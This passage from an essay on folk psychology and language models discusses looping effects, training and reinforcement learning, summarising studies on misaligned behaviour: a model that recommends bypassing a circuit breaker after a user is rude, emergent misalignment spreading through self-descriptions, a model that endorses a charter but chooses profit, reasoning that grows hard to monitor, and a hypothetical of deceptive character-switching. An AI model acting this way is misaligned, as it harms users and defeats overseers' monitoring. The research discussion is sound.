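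Stories about people can have a similar effect. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained a model on stories in which a helper gives good advice until someone insults him, then gives harmful advice that sounds helpful. Afterwards, the Assistant gave careful advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, but recommended bypassing the breaker once the user had been rude. Retaliating for an insult is part of the folk role of anger, and the model learned it from fiction. The change would play more of that role if it also wore off after an apology and made the Assistant less patient with unrelated things.

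### Descriptions that change people

Ian Hacking argued in the 1990s that people, unlike quarks, often know how others classify them and change as a result. When doctors began to diagnose multiple personality more often, patients learned how someone with the disorder was supposed to behave. Later patients had more personalities than earlier ones, and doctors revised their account of the disorder to match. Hacking called this a looping effect.

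Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki have applied a similar idea to folk psychology as a whole. In their view, people can predict one another partly because they have trained one another to be predictable. Parents teach children to keep promises and to give reasons for what they do. If an adult praises punctuality but always arrives late, others will criticize them, and they will probably either start arriving on time or stop praising punctuality. Zawidzki calls this mindshaping. If he and McGeer are right, folk psychology succeeds partly because people enforce its norms, just as enforcing the rules of the road makes it predictable that British drivers will keep to the left.

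Churchland is right that nobody built the brain to match a description, but mindshaping weakens the point, because parents and neighbours have long corrected people's behaviour to match one.

Language models may be subject to looping too. People write about chatbots, developers train new models on that writing, and people then write about the new models. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports something like one round of this loop. Researchers trained a copy of GPT-4.1 on unpopular aesthetic preferences, which made it misaligned. They then trained the original model on the copy's descriptions of itself, and the original became misaligned too. Training the original on its own descriptions of itself did not have this effect. However, the paper notes that subliminal learning, as with the owls, could explain the result, in which case the content of the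 descriptions may not have mattered.

In the cases Hacking described, the loop changed the patients themselves. A chatbot's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so the loop mostly affects later models, and developers can choose what those models learn from.

McGeer's account also requires people to hold themselves to what they say, and models can fail at this. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, 2026) invented a job in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They trained a base model on documents about dispatchers who follow an egalitarian charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour profit, that rate fell to 13%.

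The second model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the first, but it had not learned to follow it. We would call a person like that a hypocrite, and would expect criticism to change either what he said or what he did.

### Does making a description true vindicate it?

Suppose developers train a model to be honest, and it tells the truth even in unfamiliar situations where lying would get it a better result. If a state of the model plays the role of honesty, that vindicates the concept for that model, wherever the state came from. People learn honesty from their parents, and we don't usually consider their honesty fake for that reason.

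But the result would give little support to the argument from human text, according to which learning to predict what people write produces such states. To support that argument, researchers would have to find the state, or most of its parts, in the base model before anyone trained it to fit the description.

Training may also produce only the outward signs of a trait. If judges reward replies for sounding warm, a model can earn the reward with a few stock phrases. The concept of warmth would then be no better vindicated than the alchemists' redefined mercury.

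Still, not every description can be made true. No adjustment to a stove will make it burn by releasing phlogiston. And if the kinds of honest behaviour had little in common inside a model, just as weeds have little in common botanically, training on some kinds should have little effect on the others. We can therefore test the concept of honesty by measuring how far the training spreads.

Baines and colleagues ran such a test with their invented charter. The documents described seven rules, but the later examples demonstrated only five. The documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. Researchers could repeat this with honesty by training a model on examples of admitting mistakes and reporting bad news, then testing whether it also avoided flattery. If honesty spread much further than an arbitrary bundle of rules, that would suggest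 the model was using the everyday concept and not just learning a list.

### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Imagine a model that solves 60% of problems when it reasons in ordinary English and 90% when it uses a private shorthand. It starts out using the shorthand once in a thousand attempts. The best balance between reward and penalty is then

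new odds of shorthand = old odds × e^(0.3/β)

where 0.3 is the difference between the success rates and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the model should use the shorthand about 2% of the time. With β at 0.03, it should do so about 96% of the time, and with no penalty it should always do so. Habits learned from human text can therefore survive reinforcement learning or almost disappear, depending on how strong the penalty is and how much better the alternative works.

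Real models have drifted in this direction. In January 2025 DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a base model it had trained by reinforcement learning without example conversations. R1-Zero often mixed languages while reasoning. When DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, performance fell slightly. Later that year, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "watchers", "disclaim" and "vantage" oddly, which made parts of its reasoning hard to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

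Strange wording doesn't imply strange mental states, though. If "watchers" is a model's word for the people checking its work, then it is thinking about something ordinary. Someone who uses private abbreviations to plan a holiday still has beliefs about trains. Marks and colleagues are unsure what their account predicts here. If a model treats its written reasoning as the Assistant thinking aloud, the reasoning should stay readable, but there is no reason to expect that if the model treats it as scratch work.

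Folk psychology would be harder to defend if reinforcement learning produced goals that didn't belong to any character. Marks and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to write as an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. If it switched, users would be deceived even though neither character lied, because Bob knows nothing about those Olympics and Alice isn't asked about them.

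Marks and colleagues think that training usually adapts the characters a model already has, because this is easier than building something new. But AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can also produce goal-directed behaviour from scratch, so they expect that far more post-training could make their account less reliable. They hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when developers greatly increased post-training, but this was only their impression and they hadn't measured it.

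*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found that a trained character only partly survives reinforcement learning that rewards breaking its rules. Even a neutral reward can weaken a motive. When Baines and colleagues taught the ship-dispatching job to another model by example, the documents about the charter made it choose the charter's option 34 percentage points more often than a comparison model did. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, even though following the charter and maximising profit earned the same reward. With written reasoning, the model often considered the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose profit anyway.

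### Measuring a concept before and after

To find out whether character training or reinforcement learning has more influence, researchers need to measure the same concept after each stage of training. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) did this for two judgements in six base models with 4 to 12 billion weights and their post-trained versions. It compared what probes could decode from the models' activations with the models' answers.

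One judgement was whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" are true. Laubrock's sensitivity scores can be converted into the chance that a model's answers favour a randomly chosen true statement over a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 50%:

| Model | Base | After imitating example conversations | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 | 27% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
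| OLMo 2 | 71% | 99% | 99% |
| OLMo 3 Think | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all three base models. Apertus and OLMo 2 therefore had the information before post-training, but their answers didn't properly reflect it.

Laubrock also trained a probe only on statements without "not" and applied it to statements with "not". In the base versions of Apertus and OLMo 2, it favoured the true statement less than 20% of the time, because it detected whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the negation. After the models were trained to imitate example conversations, the figure rose to 98% for Apertus and 69% for OLMo 2. In this case, post-training brought the models' representations closer to the everyday concept of truth.

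The other judgement was whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes did well at this before and after post-training, but the models' answers were poor, and on average post-training made them worse. On summaries of textbook chapters, Gemma 3 12B's answers favoured the right text 88% of the time before post-training and 68% afterwards. Where Laubrock could examine each stage, most of the change came from imitating example conversations, and the later stages, including reinforcement learning, usually added little.

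The two judgements may have changed in opposite directions because the example conversations for OLMo 2 and Apertus included thousands of requests to judge whether something was true, while Laubrock found none about who had written a text. Laubrock then added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to OLMo 2's training. The model's answers about authorship improved greatly for news and textbook summaries, but became worse than guessing for short chat messages. Probes could still detect who had written those messages about as accurately as before.

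Post-training can therefore change how a model uses a concept while leaving the concept itself mostly intact, though in OLMo 2 the representation of the negated statements changed too. For folk psychology, this means that finding anger in a base model doesn't settle whether anger will influence the chatbot that developers make from it. Laubrock's results don't concern moods, and they can't show what much heavier reinforcement learning would do to larger models.

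A few comparisons cover moods and preferences, but only at the beginning and end of post-training. Sofroniew and colleagues found that post-training made vectors such as "gloomy" and "reflective" more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and more intense ones such as "exasperated" less active. Marks and colleagues gave the same model a message in which a user offers it one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and cut the message off just before the result. When heads meant working out a probability with dice, one of Claude's favourite tasks, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water, Claude continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many such pairs of tasks, the base model typically gave heads and tails about equal chances.

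The preference therefore came from post-training, and it affected text that the user, not the Assistant, was supposed to be writing. It resembles wishful thinking, although Claude might simply have learned to avoid text that leads towards something harmful.

For anger, researchers could save copies of a base model after it had been trained to imitate example conversations and at several points during reinforcement learning. In each copy, they would check whether the original direction still separated angry texts from calm ones, whether it activated when someone obstructed the model, and whether steering along it changed unrelated choices. They could also split the training into two branches, one that continued with character training and one that rewarded only correct answers. If the direction in the second branch still activated on angry letters but not when someone obstructed the model,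 the model would have kept the concept of anger but lost the state.
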